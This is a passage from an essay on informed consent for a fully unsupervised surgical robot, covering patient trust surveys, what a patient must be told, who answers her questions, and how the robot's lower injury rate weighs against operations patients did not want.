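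None of these surveys covered a robot that worked without a clinician and had proved safer than surgeons. Better results might persuade many people to accept such a robot, since Shen and colleagues found that safety and reliability strongly influenced attitudes. But better results might not be enough. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* describes another study in which telling people that AI was better at diagnosis did not increase their trust in it. Trust rose sharply when people could choose between the AI and a doctor, although the researchers also nudged them heavily towards the AI.

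### What the patient has to know

A choice is only useful to a patient who understands it. Chappell and Teven discuss an invented patient, Ms A, who worries that a machine will perform parts of her operation. They say her surgeon should explain the risks, benefits and alternatives, which parts the machine does by itself, and what the surgeon does meanwhile. The surgeon should also admit that nobody can fully explain how the software reaches its decisions. If Ms A understands that the robot would probably give her a better result and still refuses it, Chappell and Teven would respect her decision and, if necessary, refer her to another surgeon.

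With an unsupervised robot, the patient would also need to know that no clinician will be watching, what will happen if the robot stops halfway, and which of her reasons it can't take into account. In *Patient perception of robotic-assisted spine surgery*, 80 of 116 respondents believed that a robot could perform most or all of an operation, so many patients might not realise that this robot was unusual. Advertising could mislead them further. *From expectations to experiences* cites a study which found that phrases such as "state of the art" make people more likely to choose robotic surgery, whatever the clinical evidence.

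Somebody also has to answer her questions. Software might answer them more accurately than a doctor, but patients in *Exploring Patient Perspectives, Engagement, and Output Quality* preferred a human doctor with less accurate information to an AI assistant alone. A trained adviser could answer many of her questions, but if she wants to know whether waiting would be dangerous for her, she needs a medical opinion. A doctor who gave one and could call off the surgery would in effect be approving the plan, so the robot would no longer be fully unsupervised. Giving up that much autonomy seems worthwhile, because a conversation before the operation takes little of a doctor's time and doesn't interfere with anything the robot does well.

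A patient may accept a robot that can't weigh all her reasons, but only if she has been told what it will miss. People already accept surgeons who never ask what they are afraid of. She can weigh her fears, her faith and her family's needs herself, then give the robot instructions, such as not to use donated blood. She can't do this for facts that emerge while she is unconscious, so the robot has to be able to respond to those.

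For a patient on an island with no surgeon, refusing the robot may mean refusing surgery. Her consent can still be valid, because the robot gives her an option she didn't have before. A city hospital that dismissed its surgeons and then offered patients the robot or nothing would have a much weaker claim to valid consent, because it would have removed the alternative itself.

The robot's lower injury rate doesn't address the complaint of a patient who didn't want the operation. Suppose 1% of the patients surgeons operate on, and 2% of those the robot operates on, would have declined if they had understood their options. In 100,000 operations, the robot would injure 200 fewer bile ducts but perform 1,000 more operations that patients didn't want. A hospital that wanted the robot's better results would therefore have to make sure that a person asked each patient beforehand whether she wanted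 the operation.
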